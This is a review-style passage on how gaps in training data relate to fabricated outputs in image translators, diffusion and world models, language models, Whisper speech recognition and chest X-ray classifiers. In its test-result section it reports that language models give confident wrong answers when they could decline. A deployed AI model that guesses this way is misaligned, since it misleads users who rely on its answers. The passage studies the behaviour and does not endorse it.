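An experiment that predates today's image generators shows that the effect of unbalanced data also depends on the training objective. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained three types of network to turn one type of brain scan (Flair) into another (T1). For each type of network, they varied the share of T1 training images that contained a tumour from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, producing 33 models in total.

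One type of model, CycleGAN, learns to translate Flair brain scans into T1 scans without being given matched pairs. It is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real T1 scans. If none of the real T1 scans contains a tumour, the discriminator can identify a translated image by its tumour, so CycleGAN learns to erase tumours. If they all contain tumours, it learns to add them to healthy brains. The more tumours the T1 images contained, the more often a separate classifier found one in the translated scans.

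CycleGAN also has to translate each image back and recover the original. This requirement doesn't protect the tumour, because the network can hide the information it needs for the reverse translation elsewhere in the translated image.

Another type of network used only the L1 loss, the average difference between each pixel of the translated image and the same pixel of the patient's real T1 scan. Removing a tumour makes those pixels wrong, and this network had no reward for matching the overall mix of images to offset the penalty. It kept healthy and diseased brains distinct at almost every share of tumours in its training data, and failed on tumours only when that data contained none. A network trained only on brains with tumours could still translate healthy ones, because every such scan also includes healthy tissue.

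The comparison is not entirely fair, because the L1 network learned from matched pairs, while half of CycleGAN's Flair images contained tumours whatever the share in its T1 images. A third type of network helps to separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the mismatched data, since it had a discriminator but learned from the same matched pairs as the L1 network. The classifier's results for its images were fairly stable, yet tumours visibly grew as their share of the training data rose. The discriminator therefore had some effect of its own, and the mismatched data probably made that effect much larger in CycleGAN. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain.

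### Images that fall between clusters

Diffusion models, which most current image generators use, can invent combinations in another way. They start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score function, which gives the direction that would make the image more like the training data. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in this estimate can produce images that lie between two clusters of real ones, an effect the researchers call mode interpolation.

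Their simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. The training data were 50,000 numbers in three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so numbers near 1.5 practically never occur. The true score function points down towards 1 just below that midpoint and up towards 2 just above it, jumping from about −189 at 1.49 to +189 at 1.51. A neural network learns a smoother curve, whose values near the midpoint are too small to push every sample into a cluster, so some samples end up in between.

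When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the true score function, no samples fell between the clusters, which is strong evidence that the smoothing was the cause. Samples between clusters became less frequent when the researchers used more training data, took more steps to remove the noise, or moved the clusters further apart. In a square grid of 25 clusters, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

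The same thing happened with pictures. In one dataset, each image could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the generated images contained a repeated shape. In the network's internal representation, images with two squares lay between images with a square near the top and images with one near the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers in 40 of the roughly 130 generated images that the researchers checked. They suggest that mode interpolation explains these errors too, but they could not compare the network with a true score function for hands.

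More data helped here, whereas Uselis and colleagues found that more images of the same pairings hardly helped a classifier handle pairings missing from its training data. The two results are compatible. A larger sample that never contains two squares is stronger evidence that such images don't exist, which is true in this dataset. But if a collection of portraits lacks older women in laboratory coats because of sampling bias, more portraits from the same source could likewise teach a model not to produce them. The training data alone doesn't show which kinds of missing images should be missing.

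### A world model in thinly covered states

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested the effect of training data coverage on a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a video from the previous frames and an action. Robots and game-playing programs can use world models to plan. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, such as moving objects with a robot arm and playing Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later.

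They describe three kinds of failure. The model may misread the scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze it knows. It may ignore the action and show a plausible future that would follow from any action. Or it may let the scene drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong. To predict these failures without knowing the right answer, they devised three error signals:

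- **Round-trip residual:** The model turns its internal code for a predicted frame into a picture and then back into a code. A large change suggests that the picture contains something it cannot represent.
- **Flow instability:** The model refines each frame in several steps. This signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps.
- **Inter-seed variance:** The model predicts the same frame several times from different random noise. This signal measures how much the predictions disagree.

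All three measures are high in fast-moving scenes, so the researchers divide them by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 new sequences, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error. In maps of four tasks, the round-trip residual was highest in positions the training data rarely included, especially near the edges of the area visited.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is inherently a matter of data coverage, but some of their own results are less clear. They measured how well different quantities identified the tasks on which the model failed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for drifting scenes, while the number of training frames from each task scored only 0.60 and 0.53. Coverage may still matter within a task, as the maps suggest, but a simple count per task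 did little better than chance. For drifting scenes, the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so much of what looks like an effect of sparse data may come from some scenes being hard to predict.

Changing the training data gives better evidence about the cause. In one experiment, the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of a video model's training data, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. The researchers trained the model further, sampling every task equally instead of every frame equally. Its predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels relative to a baseline that repeats the last frame, which corresponds to about 18% lower squared pixel error.

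Some of that gain could have come from the extra training. In a comparison run, the part of the model that predicts motion got the same amount of extra training on the original mix, and the gain was 0.42 decibels. Rebalancing that part's data therefore added about 0.46 decibels, or a further 10% reduction in error. Rebalancing had a clearer effect on the model's tendency to ignore actions. The measure of how much its predictions depend on the action rose by 0.29 when the data for both parts was rebalanced, but by only 0.02 in the comparison run.

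Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories (recordings of single attempts) for each of the ten tasks that were not in the model's training data. They fine-tuned the model on these and on 50 trajectories from each of ten tasks it had already been trained on, then used it to plan actions. The table shows the average score on the ten new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random actions score 0.118.

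| Source of the new trajectories | Score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the round-trip residual was high | 0.325 |
| An expert program | 0.362 |
| A person playing | 0.362 |

New data helped only if they showed useful behaviour. Adding fifty recordings of a robot doing nothing made planning worse than adding no new data, even though the recordings greatly improved the model's ability to reconstruct the scenes. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

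### From simulated states to groups of people

Hansen and Wang caution that their findings may not hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots. Applying them to groups of people is a larger step, because the same rules of motion apply everywhere in a simulator, so a model that has seen enough nearby positions can often work out what happens in a new one. The risk for older rural patients, however, may depend on something that can't be learned from similar patients' records, such as visits from a nurse.

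A simulator also returns the correct next frame for any action a researcher tries. A hospital with too few records of older rural patients, by contrast, has to find more of these patients and obtain their records, which may contain the same errors and unfair judgements as those it already has.

The finding about useful behaviour is more likely to carry over. Fifty records of older rural patients from one healthy village would add to the count for that group but teach a model little about patients who develop complications. The number 50 does not indicate how many people a dataset needs, because a single trajectory in these tasks contains 25 to 1,000 frames, each with the correct outcome of an action, while a patient's record may contain only one outcome.

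## Observations of released language models asked about rare subjects

Developers of the leading language models don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't change it or count how often a subject appears in it. They can still ask a released model about famous and obscure subjects and compare its errors. For this they need a stand-in for that frequency, such as a research paper's citation count or a state's population.

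### Naming the authors of a paper

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave language models the title and year of a research paper and asked who wrote it. From 1.92 million papers published up to 2019, they drew 9,108 in eight scientific fields, aiming for 100 papers per field in each of 13 citation bands. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They scored each answer by

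error rate = (invented + missing) / (correct + invented + missing)

For example, if a paper has five authors and the model names three of them plus two other people, the error rate is 4/7, or 57%.

For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came among well-known papers. Averaged over the models, the share of names that were invented was 98% in the lowest citation band, 90% in the band of 65 to 128 citations and 24% in the highest.

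The sample understates the models' error rates because it under-represents papers with fewer than 33 citations, which make up nearly 79% of the 1.92 million papers. GPT-4o's average error rate in the sample was 91%, but weighting each citation band by its real share of papers raises it to about 97%.

The pattern held in every field. After the researchers adjusted for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by about 35%, which would lower an error rate of 90% to about 85%.

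### A prompt that did not allow "I don't know"

The models had no web search, and the prompt required a list of names with no option to decline, so a model that lacked the authors' names could only invent some. The 98% error rate was measured under these conditions, and a chatbot that can decline or look up the paper might invent far fewer names.

The models also tended to give too many names. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were invented.

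Zhong and colleagues tried two other prompt wordings on DeepSeek-R1, and the link with citations hardly changed. But neither wording gave the model the option to decline. If models decline mostly when a paper is obscure, the link between rarity and invented names could be much weaker in ordinary use.

### Citations as a stand-in for frequency

Zhong and colleagues checked whether highly cited papers appear more often in web text. They counted Google results for each paper's title and authors, and matches for the title and first author in two open collections of training text.

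Google returned 49 million results for one uncited paper with a short title, so the researchers discarded the highest fifth of the counts in each band. The remaining counts averaged about three in every band up to 128 citations and 282 in the highest band. In the larger text collection, the average rose from 0.02 matches in the lowest band to 661 in the highest.

A few famous papers account for much of that rise. The median paper had no matches in any band except the highest, even among papers with over 2,000 citations. Exact matching evidently misses many mentions, and capitalising every word of the titles cut the highest band's average from 661 to 18.

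Citations therefore separate very famous papers from the rest reasonably well, but the checks provide little evidence about the difference between a paper with five citations and one with 50. Errors fall fastest in the upper bands, where the counts also rise most clearly, as expected if frequency matters.

### Recognising authors the model could not name

Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same papers as a multiple-choice test. Each question offered the true list of authors and three wrong lists of the same length, naming other authors in the field. The researchers corrected the scores for guessing, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the true first author and replaced one other name with a real collaborator of that author. For papers with one author, the wrong answers were three of the author's collaborators.

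| Citations | Invented share of names given, average of three models | Score with random wrong lists, GPT-4o | Score with one collaborator swapped in, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98.1% | 78.9% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 85.5% | 98.3% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58.0% | 98.2% | 86.8% |
| Over 4,096 | 23.9% | 100.0% | 94.5% |

The researchers conclude that the model often has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. If so, a fact's absence from the training data would be a poor explanation for many of these errors. Rarity could still cause them if a fact appears in the data often enough for the model to recognize it but too seldom for the model to recall it.

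The test may overstate what GPT-4o knows about each paper because the options give it a hint. The test proposed by Kim and colleagues doesn't allow hints. When the wrong lists are random, a model could pick the right one by knowing that one of the names belongs to someone who works on the paper's topic. This is harder in the collaborator version, where the score for the least-cited papers drops by a third.

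The collaborator version may also give away some answers. Suppose the true authors are A, B and C, and the wrong lists are A, X, C; A, B, Y; and A, Z, C. Across the four lists, A, B and C each appear at least twice, while X, Y and Z appear once each. A model could therefore pick the true list by choosing the most frequent names, without knowing anything about the paper. This clue disappears if every wrong list replaces the same author, and it can't arise for papers with one or two authors.

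### Whose names the models invented

The invented names roughly matched the ethnic make-up of the dataset, according to a program that classifies surnames. Chinese names made up 16.2% of author names in the dataset and 17.3% of the invented ones. The match was looser when the researchers counted each distinct name once. English and other Western names were then 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented names as in the dataset, and Russian names were 0.60 to 0.67 times as common.

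This result covers only the names the models produced, so it doesn't show whether the models made more errors on papers by some groups of authors than by others. A model could replace a Korean author with an English one on one paper and do the reverse on another, and the totals would still match.

### Medical codes that do not exist

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, the study of medical codes described earlier, seems to contradict these findings because it found a correlation of only −0.04 between a concept's frequency and invented codes. Besides the limits of a straight-line correlation, there are three other reasons to doubt that this result counts against an effect of frequency.

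The researchers estimated frequency from hospital discharge summaries. The phrases that produced the most invented codes were mostly abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which describe the size of red blood cells. Doctors write these abbreviations constantly, but they seldom write the SNOMED CT number beside them. A model has to recall which number goes with a concept, and that pairing may be rare in the training data even when the concept is common in hospitals.

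The study also counted a code as invented only if it was missing from the current catalogue. When the researchers marked the phrases to be coded, GPT-5.2 gave the right code 30% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time. The other 56% of its answers were real codes for the wrong concept. The correlation therefore covers about a fifth of the model's errors, and frequency may predict the rest better. These shares are uncertain because much of the answer key came from the researchers' own commercial software.

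Each code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. A model that gets all but one digit of a code right can therefore still produce one that doesn't exist.

Models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, which the researchers think are less common in training data. This result fits the idea that models do worse on rare concepts, but the correlation was only 0.09. The models almost stopped inventing codes when they could choose from a list of candidates, but they still performed far worse overall than specialised programs.

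### Laws in three cities

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 100 legal problems in each of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The problems came from Reddit posts, with any sign of where they had happened removed. Each model was asked to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and marked the summaries.

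The share of answers with an error was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The share with a major error was 24%, 37% and 46%, respectively. The models invented a whole law in only 0.5% of answers. They usually cited a real law but gave a non-existent section or described the section wrongly.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the web may contain more text about the law of California, which has 39 million people, than about that of New South Wales, which has 8 million. They could not check this and did not try to establish a cause. Some places' laws are also easier to cite than others. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most subjects, and 78 for London.

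A comparison within Sydney avoids some of these problems. Australia's main employment law, the Fair Work Act, applies nationwide, while the main tenancy law, the Residential Tenancies Act, applies only in New South Wales. Errors appeared in 39% of the models' answers that cited the Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act.

Housing questions may simply be harder, but the results for the other cities suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

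| City | Errors on employment | Errors on housing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 43% | 55% | 12 points |
| London | 48% | 61% | 13 points |
| Sydney | 41% | 79% | 37 points |

The models did about as well on employment problems for Sydney as for Los Angeles, but much worse on housing problems for Sydney, as expected if models do worse on subjects with less training text. However, each percentage is based on only 25 problems put to three models, and the two Australian laws differ in more than the number of people they cover.

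### Facts about countries

WorldBench (Moayeri et al., 2024) tests language models with the same questions about every country, using World Bank statistics such as population. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), models made notably more errors about lower-income countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. Using identical questions keeps the type of fact constant but not the quality of the sources, because a country's statistics may exist in several conflicting versions.

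*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which models recalled events in the United States much better than events in France or Brazil. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested checked statements from richer regions, such as North America, more accurately than statements from poorer ones, such as Africa.

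These studies commonly attribute the errors to a shortage of training data, but the evidence is indirect and sometimes inconsistent. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* cites an audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of text, video and speech datasets on average. Yet in *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, models did best on South American, North American and European subjects and worst on African and Asian ones.

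Both findings can be right, because people elsewhere also write about South America, and a model's knowledge of a place depends more on text about it than on text from it. The *ListQA* comparison may also be uneven, because its questions differ between continents. North American subjects make up 78% of the test, so a model's overall score barely reflects its knowledge of Africa. Badhe and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often obscure failures on rare facts in this way.

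### Health advice for Asian American subgroups

In *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025), Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for the important health issues facing each of 21 Asian American subgroups, and collected 1,000 responses for each. They then compared the model's ranking of health conditions for each subgroup with its ranking for "Asian American". On a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship, the Chinese and Taiwanese rankings each scored 0.77, the Sri Lankan 0.30 and the Indian 0.22.

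These figures measure similarity and can't serve as error rates. Health risks differ between the subgroups, so a good answer for one should often differ from the general answer. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues cite a diabetes rate of 12.6% among Indian and Pakistani Americans and 4.3% among Chinese Americans. A model that gave every subgroup the same list would score a perfect 1 while ignoring such differences. The score also doesn't follow group size, since Indian Americans, one of the largest of the 21 subgroups, had the lowest score.

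### What else changes with frequency

Besides being mentioned more often, a famous paper has its authors' full names on more websites, has more people correcting mistakes in its record, and is more likely to be free to read. Statistical controls for field and year don't remove these differences. For countries with less text about them, a larger share of that text may also be in languages that a model handles less well. The legal study avoided that problem by using three English-speaking cities.

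Observations of released models can't show how much an error rate would fall if a developer added more text about a subject and changed nothing else. The fine-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues directly changed how often facts appeared, but they used invented facts. In both kinds of evidence, models tend to make more errors on rarer facts. Neither gives the size of the effect for real subjects in a leading model.

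The results do not apply directly to groups of people. A paper has one correct list of authors, and its citation count roughly measures how well known it is. Researchers have no comparable count for older rural women, and many questions about them have no single correct answer.

### Separating ignorance from guessing

The authorship study left the models no choice about answering, so it could not separate missing knowledge from guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures knowledge and guessing separately. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining, so that the scoring doesn't reward guessing. Its guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, is

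guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%, and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% that it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions that it did not answer correctly. At these rates, if each model failed to answer 30% of a set of questions correctly, Claude Fable 5.2 would give wrong answers to more than 15% of the set and Gemini 4 Argon to about 1%.

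Missing knowledge can't explain most of that difference, because the rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The comparison is imperfect, since each model fails on different questions and models may guess more often on some questions than on others.

A model's lack of factual knowledge and its tendency to guess are separate problems. Small models generally have less factual knowledge, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a guessing rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy but guessed far more often.

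Guessing can also change quickly between generations of models. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it had the highest accuracy on the test. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have little effect on the guessing rate, which counts only missed questions.

The published rates cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, but don't show whether a model guesses more often about some groups of people than others. A low overall rate could hide frequent guessing about a small group, in the same way that good overall calibration can hide confident errors.

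Models' internal signals appear to contain information about how obscure a subject is before the models answer. Zhong and colleagues examined these signals in Qwen3-32B, an open model, just before it named a paper's authors. A simple statistical method could predict 62% of the variation in papers' citation counts, measured on a logarithmic scale, from the signals, compared with 13% from the title alone. A developer might be able to use such signals to make a model decline to answer or search the web when a subject is obscure, although the researchers did not test this.

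## Observations of speech and medical systems used on under-represented people

A speech recogniser or an X-ray classifier works on a recording or image of the person it serves. If that person's voice or body is unlike those in the training data, reference works can't fill the gap. But someone can often check the output against the recording or image, so researchers have been able to measure errors on several under-represented groups.

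### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves in speech. The researchers cut recordings of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, with 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group without speech impairments.

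Whisper's fabrications often change from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed the segments twice in the spring of 2023. They looked for pairs of transcripts that differed by several words and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked these by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187 segments. Fabrications occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. After the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. The method misses any fabrication that was the same in both runs, so the true rates are probably higher.

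The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with fabrications to be harmful. Some described violence, others invented names, relationships or illnesses, and others imitated a video presenter or gave a web address. One speaker retelling a story said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a mention of a blood-soaked stroller.

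In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced fabrications, and nine of those 12 came from speakers with aphasia. Some of this drop would have happened without the update, because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper had already failed, and its failures vary from run to run.

### Six systems with the same weakness

OpenAI has not released Whisper's training recordings, so nobody outside the company can count how many of the speakers have aphasia. They are probably rare, since aphasia affects about 0.06% of people. At that rate, about 400 of the 680,000 hours of training audio would be their speech.

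A follow-up study suggests that a shortage of such speech does not by itself make a system invent sentences. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 6,185 AphasiaBank segments through six commercial systems in October 2023. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number spoken. All six systems did worse on speakers with aphasia than on the control group. Rev AI's error rates were 12% and 6% respectively, and Whisper's were 14% and 6%. The gaps narrowed to one to five percentage points when the researchers compared segments with similar speakers, background noise and word counts.

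The researchers confirmed fabrications in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia, and found none in spot checks of the other five systems. If all six developers had little aphasic speech to train on, that could explain the ordinary errors, but the fabrications would have to come from something specific to Whisper.

### Pauses as a rival explanation

Whisper generates text one token at a time, much as a language model does, guided by the audio. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that it fabricates text during pauses, when the audio contains only background noise. People with aphasia pause more. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% of a control segment. If they are right, long pauses would have the same effect for any speaker.

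The study's data support this only in part. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts fabrication from pauses (measured as the non-vocal share of the audio), word count, aphasia and several personal characteristics. The coefficient for the non-vocal share is 0.951, so the 26-point difference between the groups multiplies the odds of a fabrication by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or 1.28. Aphasia itself multiplies the odds by a further 1.44, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 2.16. Speakers with aphasia also say about four fewer words per segment, which lowers their odds by about a fifth.

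In another check, which compared segments with similar speakers, pauses and speaking rates, the aphasia group still had significantly more fabrications. The paper gives the rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but these would amount to less than one fabrication in the sample of 2,352 segments, so the correct figures are presumably 2% and 0.6%. In the later study by Mei and colleagues, pauses and aphasia also each predicted fabrication when the other was held constant. Pauses therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Unusual pronunciation, broken-off words and a shortage of training examples could contribute to the rest.

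Mei and colleagues also tested what triggers fabrications by making seven altered versions of each of 241 recordings. The alterations included adding ten seconds of silence at the start, adding noise throughout and cutting the speaker off early. Loud noise throughout and early cuts significantly increased fabrications, but the added silence did not. Across all versions, 85 fabrications came from speakers with aphasia and 65 from the control group, but no single alteration produced a significant difference between the groups.

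The result for silence may not count against the pause explanation, because the researchers inserted perfect digital silence, whereas a real pause contains breathing and room noise. Perfect silence is also a common input for Whisper, which pads every recording shorter than 30 seconds with it.

### Text written over sounds without speech

Giving Whisper recordings in which nobody speaks tests the rival explanation more directly. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. A small set of phrases recurred. This shows that Whisper can invent text without an unusual speaker.

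How often Whisper invents text varies greatly with the type of sound. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports that the same version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. These rates do not apply directly to people with aphasia, whose segments are mostly speech. Whisper invented text in only 1.7% of their segments, so a pause within a sentence is evidently much less likely to trigger invented text than a clip without speech.

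The explanation based on pauses may still involve a different kind of data gap. Zolkepli points out that developers often train new speech models on Whisper's transcripts. They first cut the audio to the parts with speech and filter out suspicious text, so the new training data contains almost no clips whose correct transcript is empty. If Whisper's own training data had a similar shortage, it would be missing a kind of sound rather than a kind of speaker. More recordings of fluent people in quiet rooms would not fill that gap, and recordings of people with aphasia would help only if they included long pauses with correct transcripts.

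### What the repairs reveal

Two recent methods reduce these fabrications without retraining Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared Whisper's internal signals on non-speech clips that it transcribed as text with those on clips that it correctly left blank, then removed the part of the signal that best separated the two. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted signals earlier, where Whisper processes the sound.

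Other repairs add training examples. In Zolkepli's experiments, some of the added clips had no speech and an empty transcript. Others had a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching".

| Repair | Test | Clips with invented text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, applied to all audio | Three versions of Whisper on three sets of non-speech clips | 31.3% | 2.4% |
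| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, applied only to likely non-speech | Same | 31.3% | 3.7% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Large-v3 on non-speech clips | 86.9% | 27.3% |
| Zolkepli, best retrained model | Large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise | 61.9% | 2.4% |

The first two repairs remove most of the fabrications on non-speech clips without adding recordings of any group, so Whisper must already have contained much of the information needed to tell speech from noise. The CoDA method similarly recovered rare facts that a language model had stored but was not using.

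The effect of retraining depends on which data is added. One earlier model, trained with many non-speech clips, wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41.1% of real spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their data included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recovery of real phrases in 32. This is good evidence that missing examples cause some of the errors, although again the examples were of particular sounds and phrases.

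Only one of these repairs was tested on speech from people with aphasia. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) retrained Whisper on data in which 1% of the samples were noise with an empty transcript. They used the new model to transcribe the AphasiaBank recordings on which Koenecke and colleagues had found fabrications. It produced no harmful fabrications, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. This fits the pause explanation, but because the recordings were selected for past failures, rerunning the original Whisper would also have produced fewer fabrications. The training data also included many hesitations such as "uh" and "um", which may have helped.

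A repair can also harm the people it is meant to help, because a system that more readily treats sound as silence may delete faint or halting speech. The milder version of Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's repair wrongly rejected 0.4% to 10.0% of real speech, depending on the Whisper version and test set. They measured this on people reading audiobooks aloud, so the loss could be larger for people with aphasia.

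### How a count depends on the grader

Any count of fabrications depends on who or what decides that a passage is invented. In both aphasia studies, people made the final decision. Mei and colleagues tried using generative AI to classify the transcripts but did not use the results. Larger studies often rely on a language model as the grader, because people can't read every output. If the grader makes more mistakes on one group, it can create or hide a difference between groups:

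measured rate = true rate × share of fabrications caught + (1 − true rate) × share of sound outputs wrongly flagged

Suppose a system fabricates in 1% of transcripts for both groups, and three models grade its output. The numbers are invented.

| Grader | Fabrications caught (control / aphasia) | Sound transcripts flagged (control / aphasia) | Measured rate (control / aphasia) |
|---|---|---|---|
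| Model A | 90% / 90% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.4% / 1.4% |
| Model B | 90% / 90% | 0.5% / 1.5% | 1.4% / 2.4% |
| Model C | 90% / 40% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.4% / 0.9% |

Model B flags 70% more fabrications for speakers with aphasia than for other speakers, and Model C flags about a third fewer, although the true rates are equal. Because fabrications are rare, small differences in false alarms have a large effect on these results. More than 60% of the transcripts that Model B flags in the aphasia group are false alarms.

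A grader's mistakes are likely to differ by group. Speech with repeated and broken-off words is harder to compare with a transcript, so a grader trained mostly on fluent text may mark a faithful transcript as fabricated. A grader that checks facts without an answer key may have the same gaps as the model it is grading. If so, it will accept an invented fact about an obscure person that it would reject about a famous one.

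Human graders face a milder version of the problem, because they must define fabrication and choose which transcripts to read. Mei and colleagues counted text in the wrong language, which appeared in 35 of their 56 cases, while Koenecke and colleagues did not. Mei and colleagues also read only the 1,198 transcripts with the worst automatic scores, and speakers with aphasia tend to get worse scores. Differences like these partly explain why the fabrication rate for speakers with aphasia was about 1.4 times the control group's in Koenecke's study and more than seven times in Mei's. A researcher who uses a model as the grader can reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of outputs from each group, including some that the model approved.

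### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Medical images raise the same problem, because a program often supplies the labels treated as correct. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large US collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. Programs had extracted the disease labels from doctors' written reports. The researchers measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a labelled disease whom the model marked "no finding".

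In MIMIC, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and rates were highest among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

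A group's rarity in the data does not explain this pattern well. Among the groups with raised rates, patients under 20 supplied only 2% of the MIMIC images, but women supplied 48%. Asian patients supplied 3%, compared with 19% for Black patients, yet did not have a raised rate. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, patients under 20 supplied less than 1% of the images, but patients aged 20 to 40, who supplied 13%, had the highest underdiagnosis rate. Among groups defined by more than one trait, the smallest were not consistently the worst served.

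### A 20-point gap between groups of similar size

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a newer type of model that learned by matching X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports. On the MIMIC dataset, its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

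CheXzero was trained on MIMIC, so MIMIC's make-up is a reasonable guide to the model's training data. MIMIC contains 25,350 images of women aged 18 to 40 and 29,209 of women over 80. If errors fell with the square root of the number of examples, the younger women's error rate would be about 7% higher in relative terms, such as 21.5% instead of 20%. The difference in image counts is far too small to explain a gap of 20 points.

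Even when group totals are similar, the training data can have fewer examples of a more specific combination of traits. If fewer of the younger women were ill, the model was trained on fewer examples of young women with each disease. CheXzero also started from CLIP, whose training images show an unknown mix of people. But in the allocation experiments by Alloula and colleagues, changing the share of either age group had almost no effect on how accurately a model detected fluid around the lungs.

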